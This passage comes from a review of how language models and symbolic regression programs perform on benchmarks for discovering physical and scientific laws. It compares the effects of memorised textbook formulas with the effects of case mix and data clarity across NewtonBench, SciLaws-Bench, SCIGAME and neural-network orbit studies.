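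The 108 laws, each in three settings, make 324 tasks. To check for recall, the researchers asked three models, including GPT-4.1, to guess the laws without data. None guessed any of them correctly, even with a hint that the law had been altered.

The next table gives recovery rates for some of the 11 models in the main experiment. Each rate for a single condition is based on four attempts at each of 36 laws.

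| Model | Easy law, isolated | Hard law, isolated | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 4.9% | 53.1% |
| o4-mini | 88.9% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
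| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

All of these except GPT-4.1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 and o4-mini perform almost equally well on easy, isolated laws, which are the clearest cases. On hard laws in complex systems, GPT-5 succeeds about 14 times as often as o4-mini. A benchmark with only easy, isolated laws would overstate how well both models handle hard laws in complex systems and would hide nearly all of the difference between them.

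The overall scores depend on giving all nine conditions equal weight. If 80% of tasks involved easy, isolated laws and the rest involved hard laws in complex systems, GPT-5 would score 80% and o4-mini 72%. With the proportions reversed, they would score 50% and 20%.

Recovery also falls more for some laws than for others. Averaged over the models, it fell from 68% in a simpler setting to 3.3% in the complex one for the heat transfer laws, but only from 60% to 45% for the speed of sound. The heat experiments return several power readings that depend on the heat, so a model has more to work out before it can find the law.

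### Noise and newer models

All these results come from simulations without measurement error. In a separate experiment with GPT-5-mini, Zheng and colleagues added random noise at four levels from 0.0001 to 0.1. Even the lowest level reduced the recovery rate by 12% to 16%, and each increase in noise reduced it further. The numerical error of the model's formulas hardly changed, so they still predicted well, but more of them were the wrong law.

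Strict grading may account for part of this. The grader, itself a language model, ignores the values of constants but requires exponents to match exactly, so r⁴ and r^4.03 count as different laws. With a textbook law, a model that estimates an exponent of 2.02 can correctly round it to 2. Rounding helps little with many of the altered laws, which have exponents such as 2.6, 3/7 or e (about 2.718). For example, r^e and r^2.7 differ by only 4% at r = 10. Noise therefore probably makes the altered laws harder to recover than it does real laws.

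In November 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues published NewtonBench scores for three newer models in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They tested each model with a standard procedure that alternates reasoning and experiments, and then with their own system, EpiCompass. EpiCompass makes the model record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, and review them all before it submits an answer.

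| Model | Easy law, isolated | Hard law, complex system | All tasks | All tasks, with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 3.7% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.7% | 7.4% | 37.7% | 53.0% |

The gap between clear and unclear cases is as wide for these models as for those of 2025. Even with EpiCompass, none recovered more than 18% of the hard laws in complex systems, less than half of GPT-5's 40%. But these are all small or fast models rather than flagships, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do much better. The two sets of scores also come from different teams with different set-ups, which could explain part of any difference between them.

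EpiCompass helped partly by reducing how often a model kept a hypothesis after noting evidence against it, an error that matters for altered laws. Yu and colleagues found this error in 16% of 243 attempts by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. With EpiCompass, the figure was under 10%.

Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini-2.5-flash submitted a textbook formula after its own calculations had shown that the formula was wrong. The model was looking for an altered law of heat transfer and could run code to analyse its results. It began with the familiar formula, in which heat equals mass times specific heat times the change in temperature. When that failed, it tried a few simple variations, which also failed, and then went back to the textbook formula.

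Knowing the textbook law can therefore raise a model's score on familiar laws but lower it on altered ones. A model that does badly on an altered law of gravity might do better on an equally complicated law for something it has never read about, because it would have no textbook law to give by mistake.

### Telling recall apart from case mix

Recalling a law from memory, like reading a scan already knowing the diagnosis, would inflate a model's score even if the test problems were a perfect sample of real ones. Spectrum bias, by contrast, can occur even when a model works entirely from the data. In NewtonBench, scores fall from isolated laws to complex systems and fall further with noise, and these drops correspond to spectrum bias.

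The two errors require different experiments. To measure recall, researchers can remove the names while keeping the law and the data the same, as Abhyankar and colleagues did, or remove the data and keep the names. To measure the effect of case mix, they have to make the data less revealing while keeping the names and the law the same.

NewtonBench puts the same 36 hard laws into different settings. From the clearest setting to the least clear, GPT-5's recovery rate falls from 87.5% to 40.3%, and o4-mini's from 52.8% to 2.8%. The laws are just as familiar in the complex systems, so loss of recall probably doesn't explain the drop. The added steps require more reasoning and also obscure the data, but both are part of what makes a case unclear. The losses of about 50 points are much larger than the 2 to 11 points that Einhauser and colleagues found for antibody tests. However, the NewtonBench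 losses are differences between the clearest and least clear cases, while the antibody figures are differences between clear cases and a natural mix.

The comparison between easy and hard laws is harder to interpret because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the hard laws are both more complicated and further from the textbook. A lower score on hard laws could come from the added complexity, or from a model starting with the known law and trying small changes, which works for an easy law but not for a hard one. This hardly matters for GPT-5, whose scores on easy and hard isolated laws differ by less than 3 points, within the variation between runs. For o4-mini the difference is 36 points, and the reason is uncertain.

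PySR provides a useful check because it has no memorized laws to recall. On the altered laws for the speed of sound, in the isolated setting, it recovered 83% of the easy ones, 25% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. These percentages are rough because there are only three laws at each level. They show that altered laws can become much harder even for a program that cannot rely on recall, so some of o4-mini's fall would probably have occurred even if memory had played no part.

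The effect of recall can also depend on the case mix. *PhysGym* (2025) presents simulated physics problems in which researchers control how much prior knowledge the model receives. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, count 97 problems in *PhysGym* and note that this control can separate a model's prior knowledge from its ability to discover. *PhysGym* reports that prior knowledge mattered most on the harder problems and that models ran more experiments when they had less of it.

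If this holds more widely, subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score won't correct for recall. Knowledge of the subject would raise the score mainly where the data are least clear, so scores would fall less from easy to hard problems on familiar laws than on new ones. A developer who tested only on textbook laws could then find that difficulty made little difference and wrongly conclude that case mix didn't matter.

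### Whether invented laws are a realistic mix

Altering the laws largely prevents models from relying on recall, but the people who invent the altered laws also choose how difficult they are. A model's score on these laws can therefore overestimate or underestimate its performance in research, as can its score on textbook laws.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the 108 laws in NewtonBench by physical plausibility. Seventy break no basic principle, 14 have a less serious fault, such as a force that acts unequally on two objects, and 24 have a major fault. For example, in one of the altered spring laws, the force becomes infinite as the stretch approaches zero, and in several of the heat laws, a smaller change in temperature involves more heat.

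These faults are concentrated in the hard laws, where 13 of 36 have a major fault, compared with 3 of the 36 easy laws. A model that uses physical common sense to reject absurd formulas will therefore reject some correct answers, mostly for hard laws. This could make performance drop more from easy to hard laws than it would with real laws. It does not affect the comparison between isolated laws and complex systems, because both use the same laws.

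In other respects NewtonBench is easier than research. The main experiment has no noise, and the model receives the other equations in the system. It also receives a list of the quantities that might matter, and nearly all of them do. Only nine of the 108 laws leave out a variable from the textbook version, as when the force of gravity depends on just one of the two masses. Irrelevant variables hurt the performance of most symbolic regression programs on the rebuilt Feynman tables.

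Wiemann and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks, including NewtonBench, and built DiscoverPhysics to avoid the problem. They simulated 22 worlds with unusual physics, such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The model places test particles and observes their motion with 5% noise, without being told what kinds of things might exist. To pass, it has to predict new motions accurately and explain the physics in words well enough to satisfy a grader.

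Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 11 models, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Both models tended to fail on worlds with hidden structure. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 18% within three attempts, and 36% with EpiCompass. Their percentages correspond to 11 worlds, presumably the public half, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

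These scores are much lower than GPT-5's 90% on easy, isolated laws, but they are also a poor guide to how a model would perform in a laboratory. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the worlds by hand, that each has few particles, and that the simulations lack the systematic errors of real instruments. They chose worlds that would be interesting to solve, so exotic physics is probably more common in them, and messy measurements less common, than in ordinary research. Similarly, testing a doctor on a hospital's collection of rare diseases would be demanding, but the score would be a poor guide to how often the doctor is right in an ordinary week.

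## Problems from current research used as a test set

Some researchers have taken their test problems from science itself, whereas NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics use invented laws. An early collection used nine famous laws and, where possible, the measurements that first led scientists to them. A larger collection from 2026 has 118 problems that scientists are still working on. Language models often recovered the published formulas in the larger collection, including obscure ones, but seldom recovered a law completely if any part of it was unpublished.

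### Nine laws that scientists first found in data

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, argued that existing tests misrepresent the search for an empirical law. For example, the original Feynman tables supply physical constants that scientists had to discover along with the equation. Cranmer's alternative, EmpiricalBench, has nine relations that scientists found in data before anyone derived them from theory. They include Kepler's third law, Hubble's law, the ideal gas law and Planck's law for the radiation from a hot object. Cranmer used original data where they were easy to get, such as the galaxy measurements in Hubble's 1929 paper, and otherwise generated data with realistic ranges and noise.

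Cranmer ran each of six programs five times on each law, for up to an hour per run. Most of the programs return a list of the best formula at each length. Cranmer read the lists and counted a success if the true law appeared anywhere in them.

| Method | Successful trials | Laws found in all five trials |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 35 of 45 (78%) | 7 |
| DSR | 22 of 45 (49%) | 3 |
| Operon | 9 of 45 (20%) | 1 |
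| QLattice (closed-source program) | 5 of 45 (11%) | 1 |
| EQL (neural network) | 0 of 45 | 0 |
| E2E (pre-trained neural network) | 0 of 45 | 0 |

No program ever found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Cranmer cites Planck's law as an example of a formula fitted to data that led to a new theory, quantum mechanics. PySR therefore scored 78% even though it missed one of the most important discoveries in the set.

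Even a very short law can be an unclear case if the data are poor. Under Hubble's law, a galaxy's speed is simply proportional to its distance, but PySR was the only program that reliably found the law from Hubble's own scattered measurements. DSR found it once, and Operon returned a nearly correct formula with a wrong constant factor all five times.

Real data don't always make a method look worse, though. *SRCO* (2026), a paper on a newer method, reports that PySR recovered 36% of 120 Feynman equations, Operon 40% and E2E 3%. On EmpiricalBench, PySR did far better and Operon did worse. The historical laws are mostly short, which suits PySR, and Cranmer's grading was generous, because a scientist who doesn't know the law has to choose one formula from the list. Cranmer also developed PySR, and acknowledges being more likely to use a stable set-up for it than for an unfamiliar program. DSR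 produced no usable formula in 17 of its 45 trials. Without those trials its success rate would be 79%, about the same as PySR's, but excluding them would inflate the rate, just as excluding hard-to-read ultrasound scans can inflate the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test.

The choice of laws also favours clear cases. People found every law in the collection without a program like these, so the pattern must have been plain enough for a person to see. Testing a program on these laws is like testing a diagnostic method on patients who already have a diagnosis.

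### How SciLaws-Bench works

The review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) describes a shift in its field from recovering standard equations to studying real systems through noisy and incomplete data. Test sets have begun to shift too. In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2026), Lin, Ye and colleagues made seven tasks from more than 5,000 published experiments on how AI models' performance changes with scale. They found that existing AI agents struggled to produce accurate formulas.

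Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, cover much more of science. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. They tested 14 language models, which could run code and had up to 30 turns per problem. Each problem has two versions.

In the first version, SciLaws-Real, the model receives real data and looks for a formula that predicts held-out data better than the published ones do. The fit score is

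1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula / error of the best published formula),

with negative values counted as zero. A formula that equals the best published one scores 0.5, one with half the error scores 0.75, and one with twice the error scores 0. (Problems that use R² have an equivalent score.) A separate validity score is the share of items that the formula satisfies on a checklist drawn from the scientific literature, for example that a quantity never becomes negative or always rises with temperature. A formula that hides a table of stored values in its code gets a validity score of zero.

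In the second version, SciLaws-Parallel, the model experiments on a simulator governed by an altered law, as in NewtonBench, but the original law is a formula from research and the alteration has to be scientifically plausible. For instance, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake might gain a term for the energy the rock absorbs. A model scores 0.25 for finding the relevant variables or the trend, 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 for most of the added terms as well, and 1 for the complete law.

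To generate the simulator's noise, Huang and colleagues fit the altered law to the real measurements, remove any trend from the remaining errors, and add errors drawn from this set to the simulator's output. If the errors are large, the team first shrinks them so that the law accounts for about 90% of the variation. For a law that accounts for only half of the variation in the real data, this cuts the noise to a third of its true size. The noisiest problems are therefore much less noisy in the simulator than in the laboratory.

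Average scores for some of the models, out of 100, were as follows.

| Model | Fit to real data | Validity | Recovery of altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

The recovery scores are inflated because a model that always returned the published formula, even for altered laws, would score 50. GPT-6's score of 72.5 corresponds to complete recovery of 42% of the altered laws.

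GPT-6 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the altered laws, a difference much too large to be chance. On the real data, it led by about one point in both fit and validity, which could easily be chance. Noise in the real data may leave little room for a better fit, but a developer who saw only the simulator results would have expected a larger lead.

### How many of the formulas the models knew

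To test for recall, Huang and colleagues told each model which quantity to predict and gave it the names, units and typical ranges of the inputs, but no data. They asked for the standard formula five times per problem. They counted the best published formula as recalled if at least three answers had the same form, including the exponents but not the values of other constants.

All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, some but not all recalled it for 61, and none recalled it for 46. Those 11 formulas include the Beer–Lambert law for how much light a solution absorbs and the Gutenberg–Richter law for how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas (44%) and GPT-4o-mini the fewest (15%).

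For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the same audit on the Feynman equations with ten OpenAI models, which on average recalled 58.8% of these equations and 28.3% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% and 33.9%. Taking problems from research instead of a textbook thus roughly halved recall but left it far from zero.

The models may still have known something useful about the 46 unrecalled problems. A formula recalled in two attempts out of five counts as unrecalled, and the main test gives the models a fuller description of the problem, which could help them recall the formula. The audit also covers only the best published formula. One of the 46 problems concerns how much carbon dioxide a material adsorbs at a given pressure. GPT-5.5 began by fitting four standard adsorption formulas that it already knew by name, and eventually submitted one of them, the Tóth equation,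 which slightly outperformed the published reference.

### Published formulas and altered laws

On average across the 14 models, familiarity had a large effect on whether they found the published part of an altered law but almost none on whether they found the whole law.

| | Formula recalled by all models (11 problems) | Formula recalled by none (46 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Published form recovered | 92% | 61% |
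| Complete altered law recovered | 12–13% | 12–13% |

GPT-6 recovered 42% of all the altered laws and 39% of those based on unrecalled formulas, which implies about 44% for the rest. The five-point gap between the two groups is well within chance.

An ordinary rediscovery test gives credit for the published formula. On the most familiar problems, such a test would have produced a recovery rate of 92%, about seven times the rate for complete laws. Recall does not explain all of the drop from 92% to 61%, because the formulas that every model can recall also tend to be simple, such as power laws.

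In the most extreme case, the Beer–Lambert problem, all 14 models recovered the published form and none recovered the complete law. They may have stopped looking once they recognised a familiar formula, as Gemini-2.5-flash did with heat transfer in NewtonBench. But the altered term may also have been too small to detect. Huang and colleagues set the noise in proportion to the variation of the whole law, so a term that changes the output only slightly could be hidden by the noise. Some of the altered laws could be impossible for any method to identify from the permitted experiments, but at least 42% can be identified, since GPT-6 solved them.

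Among the runs that reached the published form, models went on to find the complete law about 13% or 14% of the time on the most familiar problems and 20% or 21% of the time on the unrecalled ones. One possible explanation is that a model that doesn't remember the formula needs clear data to find even the published form, so the runs that get that far are mostly on problems where the added term is also easier to see. A model that already knows the formula can reach the published form with unclear data and then fail to find the added term. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that knowing the formula gets in the way.

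### Why models beat obscure formulas more often

The spectrum bias hypothesis predicts that models will do worse on unfamiliar problems. On the real data they did better by one measure.

| Model's formula compared with the best published one | Recalled by all models | Recalled by none |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better (error more than 4% lower) | 12% | 36% |
| About equal | 49% | 16% |
| Clearly worse, or no usable formula | 39% | 48% |

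The last row follows from the other two. Far fewer runs ended in a tie on the unfamiliar problems, so models produced both more improvements and more failures. A model that has memorized the published formula can submit it, which guarantees a roughly equal result, whereas a model that hasn't must search for a formula and may do much better or much worse. GPT-6 shows the same pattern, with clear improvements on 36% of the familiar problems and 59% of the unfamiliar ones.

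Loss of recall explains why there were fewer ties, but not why improvements rose more (24 points) than failures (9 points). Weaker published formulas probably account for much of that. A formula becomes famous partly by fitting well, and some famous formulas cannot be improved. One of the 11 familiar problems is the strength of gravity at different latitudes on an idealised Earth, for which the textbook formula is exact. GPT-5.5 recalled that formula and tied. On a problem about chiller efficiency, where it did not recall the formula, the same model removed about 60% of the error in the best published formula, which experts had presumably not spent decades refining.

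Huang and colleagues gave priority to topics where the published laws left room for improvement, which also supports this explanation. One could test it by fitting a flexible curve to each dataset and measuring how much worse the published formula fits. If the gap were as large for the famous formulas as for the obscure ones, weak reference formulas could not be the reason.

Beating a published formula is a poor substitute for recovering a law, because success depends on how good the formula is and, as Huang and colleagues point out, a better fit doesn't show that a model has found the mechanism.

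### Good fits and valid laws

For every problem, Huang and colleagues compared the models' formulas in pairs and checked whether the one with the better fit also had the higher validity score. This was true in only 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, counting each tie in validity as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. Ties pull the result towards 50%, so the relationship may be somewhat stronger than it looks. Even when the fit scores differed by at least 0.4, agreement was only 66.4%.

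A language model graded the checklists, but its grades matched those of a panel of five experts about as closely as the experts' grades matched one another, so grading errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

Qwen3.7-Max produced the best fit on a problem about gold nuclei absorbing neutrons. Its formula contained a second absorption peak at an energy where the data have none. The formula satisfied two of the five checklist items but received a validity score of zero because it broke the rule against hidden parameters.

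The opposite happened with a problem about how electric charge is distributed inside a proton. The models received 37 measurements at low energies and had to predict values at higher ones. Eight of the 14 models had a fit score of zero, yet seven of those eight satisfied every item on the checklist. GPT-5.4-mini's notes suggest why. It fitted several kinds of formula, all with nearly the same small error on the data it had, but their predictions at the highest energy in the test ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. Neither the measurements nor physical plausibility was enough to choose between the formulas.

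Fit can also be a poor guide to whether a model has found the underlying law. GPT-6's fit score on a problem was almost unrelated to how much of the altered law it recovered there (correlation 0.06). For the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on real data, but on the simulator it tried an exponential, the correct kind of formula, and then submitted a quadratic. The two settings use different laws and data, so a perfect correlation would have been surprising.

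These disagreements rarely show up in tests on clean textbook data, where a formula that fits almost perfectly over a wide range is usually the right one. With research data, a user has to decide which formula to believe, and models often choose badly. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini pick the best of five formulas it had produced in separate runs, for 60% of its picks, another of the five was at least as good in both fit and validity and better in one. Cranmer's rule, which accepts the law anywhere in a list, would have hidden this weakness.

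### Laws published after the models' training

SciLaws-Bench doesn't test the models on textbook laws under the same conditions, so it can't show how much their performance drops between textbook and research problems. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, using simulators for 20 classical laws, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, and for 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's training data reportedly end on 30 April, and those of the other models below end earlier.

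The next table shows how often a model found the exact formula when given four observations and when given none. The corrected column applies the previous section's adjustment for recall to estimate the success rate on laws that a model could not identify without data.

| Model | Classical laws, no data | Classical laws, four observations | Same, corrected for recall | New laws, no data | New laws, four observations |
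|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 66.7% | 47% | 0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.7% | 65.0% | 45% | 0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.0% | 63.3% | 44% | 0% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 31.7% | 53.3% | 32% | 0% | 12.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scores 46 points lower on new laws than on classical ones. By this rough method, recall accounts for about 19 of those points, and the other 27 or so are due to the new laws being harder to identify. This comparison is probably the closest thing to a measurement of spectrum bias between textbook problems and current research, since the models, the number of observations and the grading are the same for both. It uses three attempts at each of only 44 laws, so the figures could easily be off by several points.

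Part of the drop may come from requiring an exact match. GPT-6 Astra's predictions were within the permitted error in every run on the classical laws and in 90.3% of runs on the new ones. When it could choose its own experiments, its predictions on the new laws were also within the permitted error in every run, but it found the exact formula in only 19.4% of runs. More data improved its predictions without helping it find the law. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of working from physical intuition.

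The simulators contain no noise, and the relations are simplified versions of those in the papers. Problems based on real measurements of the same phenomena would presumably be harder.

### Which research problems qualified

SciLaws-Bench includes only problems that met several conditions. A paper had to present an established closed-form law with enough known constraints for a validity checklist. The data had to be public and plentiful enough for a reliable evaluation. At least one published formula had to predict better than a naive baseline. Huang and colleagues used a language model to help search for candidates, then had people verify the important decisions.

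These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they differ greatly from consecutive enrolment, which would mean taking every dataset that scientists brought to a discovery tool, before anyone knew whether it contained a law. The rules exclude datasets for which nobody has found a formula, which are the ones scientists most need help with. They also exclude private or scarce data. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark specifies the relevant variables and the scientific context, so a model never has to work out what to measure.

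Zhao and colleagues selected their new laws in a similar way. A language model extracted relations from papers in leading journals, and a second model checked them against the source. Cards with missing or unsupported information were candidates for revision or removal. Most of the laws are from physics. They are new to the models, but researchers had already found each one and a journal had accepted it for publication.

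Most of these rules favour clear cases, so recovery rates on the two benchmarks are probably still too high as forecasts for research in general. For example, if only one research dataset in five met the conditions for SciLaws-Bench, GPT-6's 42% recovery rate would guarantee success on only about 8% of all datasets.

Neither benchmark contains datasets known to have no simple law, so neither can measure how often a model finds a law that isn't there. The rules of SciLaws-Bench also discourage a model from declining to answer, because on the last turn it may only submit a formula, and it scores zero if it submits nothing.

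## Neural networks trained on orbits

The methods in the previous sections look for a formula in the data. Researchers can also train a neural network to predict the data and then look for a formula in the network. Two teams tried this with planetary orbits. One recovered Newton's law of gravity, while the other got a series of formulas that make no physical sense. Both used clean data on a famous law, so case mix is not the obvious explanation for the difference, and the design of the networks matters more.

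### Fitting a formula to a network's messages

The two-step method comes from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). Its lead author, Cranmer, also developed PySR. The first step is to train a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network takes the properties of the two bodies, such as their masses and positions, and computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages each body receives, and another small network uses the sum and the body's own properties to predict the body's acceleration.

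This structure resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the training does not label any message as a force. In the second step, the researchers record the messages for thousands of pairs of bodies and use symbolic regression to find a formula for the messages.

Splitting the problem this way makes the search much smaller. If a law has two parts with a billion candidate formulas each, searching for both at once covers a billion billion combinations, while searching for them separately covers two billion formulas. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the program Eureqa directly on the data for six bodies, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

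The messages should match the forces if both have the same number of components, two in a plane and three in space. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, converting each message to a force and adding the forces must give the same result as adding the messages and converting the sum. Only a linear conversion has this property, so each message has to be the true force, perhaps rotated or stretched. If a message has 100 components, the network can spread the same information over them in many other ways.

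### The force laws it recovered and missed

Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight bodies in two and three dimensions, without noise, and gave the networks the masses and charges. They compared four designs. The standard network had 100 message components, and the bottleneck network had two or three. The other two started with 100, but a penalty during training discouraged them from using them all. The L1 network was penalized for the size of its components. The KL network added randomness to its messages and was penalized for components that differed from pure noise.

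The table shows whether PySR recovered each force law in both the two-dimensional and three-dimensional simulations or in neither.

| Force | Standard | KL | L1 | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction proportional to 1/r | neither | both | both | both |
| Gravity, proportional to 1/r² | neither | neither | both | both |
| Springs | neither | both | both | both |
| Electric charges, proportional to 1/r² | neither | neither | neither | both |
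| Total | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The standard network failed every time even though it predicted about as well as the bottleneck network. On gravity in two dimensions, both had an error of 1.6. Both were tested with the same simulations and search program, so the difference between 0% and 100% recovery came from the design of the network.

The L1 column also shows a spectrum effect. The laws for gravity and electric charge have the same form, with charges in place of masses, yet the L1 network's messages matched the gravitational forces almost perfectly and the electric forces hardly at all. The bottleneck network recovered both, so how much a harder case lowers the recovery rate depends on the design. Cranmer and colleagues do not say in general when the method will succeed.

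They also simulated two kinds of force that are missing from their table of successes and failures. One switches off at short distances, and they recovered it at least once, in two dimensions with the L1 network. The other is a damped spring, which is not purely a force between pairs because the damping slows each body according to its speed. If the table included both, the bottleneck network's recovery rate could be anywhere from 8 of 12 to 12 of 12.

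Success may also depend on the search program. For springs in three dimensions with the KL network, the paper's example of a failure is a formula from Eureqa that omits the effect of distance, but its table of PySR results lists the same case as a success.

Cranmer and colleagues then tried to predict how much extra matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby, a problem with no known answer. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps. Their formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. They also repeated the analysis without the densest fifth of the clumps, then tested the network and the new formula on that fifth. The network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. The formula is evidently useful, but there is no reference standard to show whether it is the true law, or whether a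 compact law exists at all.

### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS service at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for validation. In place of the masses, they gave the network one adjustable number per body, which it fitted along with its other parameters.

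PySR then tested over a hundred million formulas on 500 examples of the forces that the network had computed. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law:

F = −G × M₁ × M₂ × **r** / r³

Here **r** is the vector from one body to the other and r is its length, so the strength of the force is proportional to 1/r². The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

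The fitted masses had an average error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses. These averages also depend on case mix. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the only evidence of its mass is its pull on other bodies. Jupiter pulls strongly on many bodies, but Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid hardly affect anything. The errors were largest for the bodies with the least influence. The average error would have been smaller in a study of only the giant planets and larger in a study of only small moons.

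In several respects this was a clear case:

- Gravity is the only force that matters much for the motion of these bodies.
- The data contain little noise. Lemos and colleagues describe them as noisy observations, but HORIZONS is an ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers calculate by fitting a model of gravity to their measurements. The model smooths out most of the measurement error, and it already contains the law that the network was supposed to find.
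- The researchers supplied the right variables, including the distance between the bodies, and no irrelevant ones.
- The law is short, and it needs only multiplication and division.

The problem was harder because the masses were hidden, the distances and forces varied enormously, and the smaller bodies were absent. Still, this was one dataset, which corresponds to one patient in the comparison with medicine. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a recovery rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

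### What the researchers built in

Lemos and colleagues say the recovery was possible only because of assumptions they built into the network. It divided the total force on each body by the body's fitted mass, following Newton's second law, and made the forces between any two bodies equal and opposite, following his third. It received only relative positions, so the solar system's overall location could not matter. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so the network would treat all directions alike, and used logarithms and spherical coordinates to handle the range of sizes.

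If all directions are alike and a force depends only on two masses and their relative position, the force must point along the line between the bodies. That left only the relation between the force's strength, the two masses and the distance to be found. Finding it is still a discovery, but a much smaller one than finding all of Newtonian mechanics.

Lemos and colleagues present their success as validation that the method can discover unknown laws. That may hold for systems in which bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other in pairs, as the method assumes, but a scientist studying a new system may not know whether its bodies do. The researchers could choose assumptions that they knew to be true of gravity, which gave them some of the advantage of a radiologist who has seen the patient's file.

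### A transformer that predicted orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict planets' orbits without building in any of Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' pull on one another, and turned the positions into sequences of tokens. They then trained the transformer to predict the next token. Its predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems.

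To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed what they call an inductive bias probe. It tests how a network generalises from a few examples:

1. Choose the quantities that should matter if the theory is right. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the answer is a simple function of these quantities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets with 100 examples each.
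3. Train a separate copy of the network briefly on each dataset, then have it predict the answers for new orbits.
4. Check whether orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities get similar predictions, and compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true quantities directly.

The transformer did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

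Vafa and colleagues also trained the network briefly to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used PySR to find a formula for its predictions. They ran PySR on five different random samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
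| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained network, and a simpler explanation is that its predictions followed no compact formula and PySR returned one anyway. If so, the formulas are false positives of a kind that a recovery rate cannot measure.

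PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five samples, so the search program worked when the forces were accurate. But the oracle had an advantage over the transformer because it received the masses. One can infer almost nothing about a planet's own mass from its orbit, which is also why Lemos and colleagues could not measure Mercury's accurately. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the training data.

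Their other tests suggest that the missing masses are not the whole explanation. In one, they used our solar system and scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The transformer's predictions were still poor. In another, they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly. PySR then returned m₁ / e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

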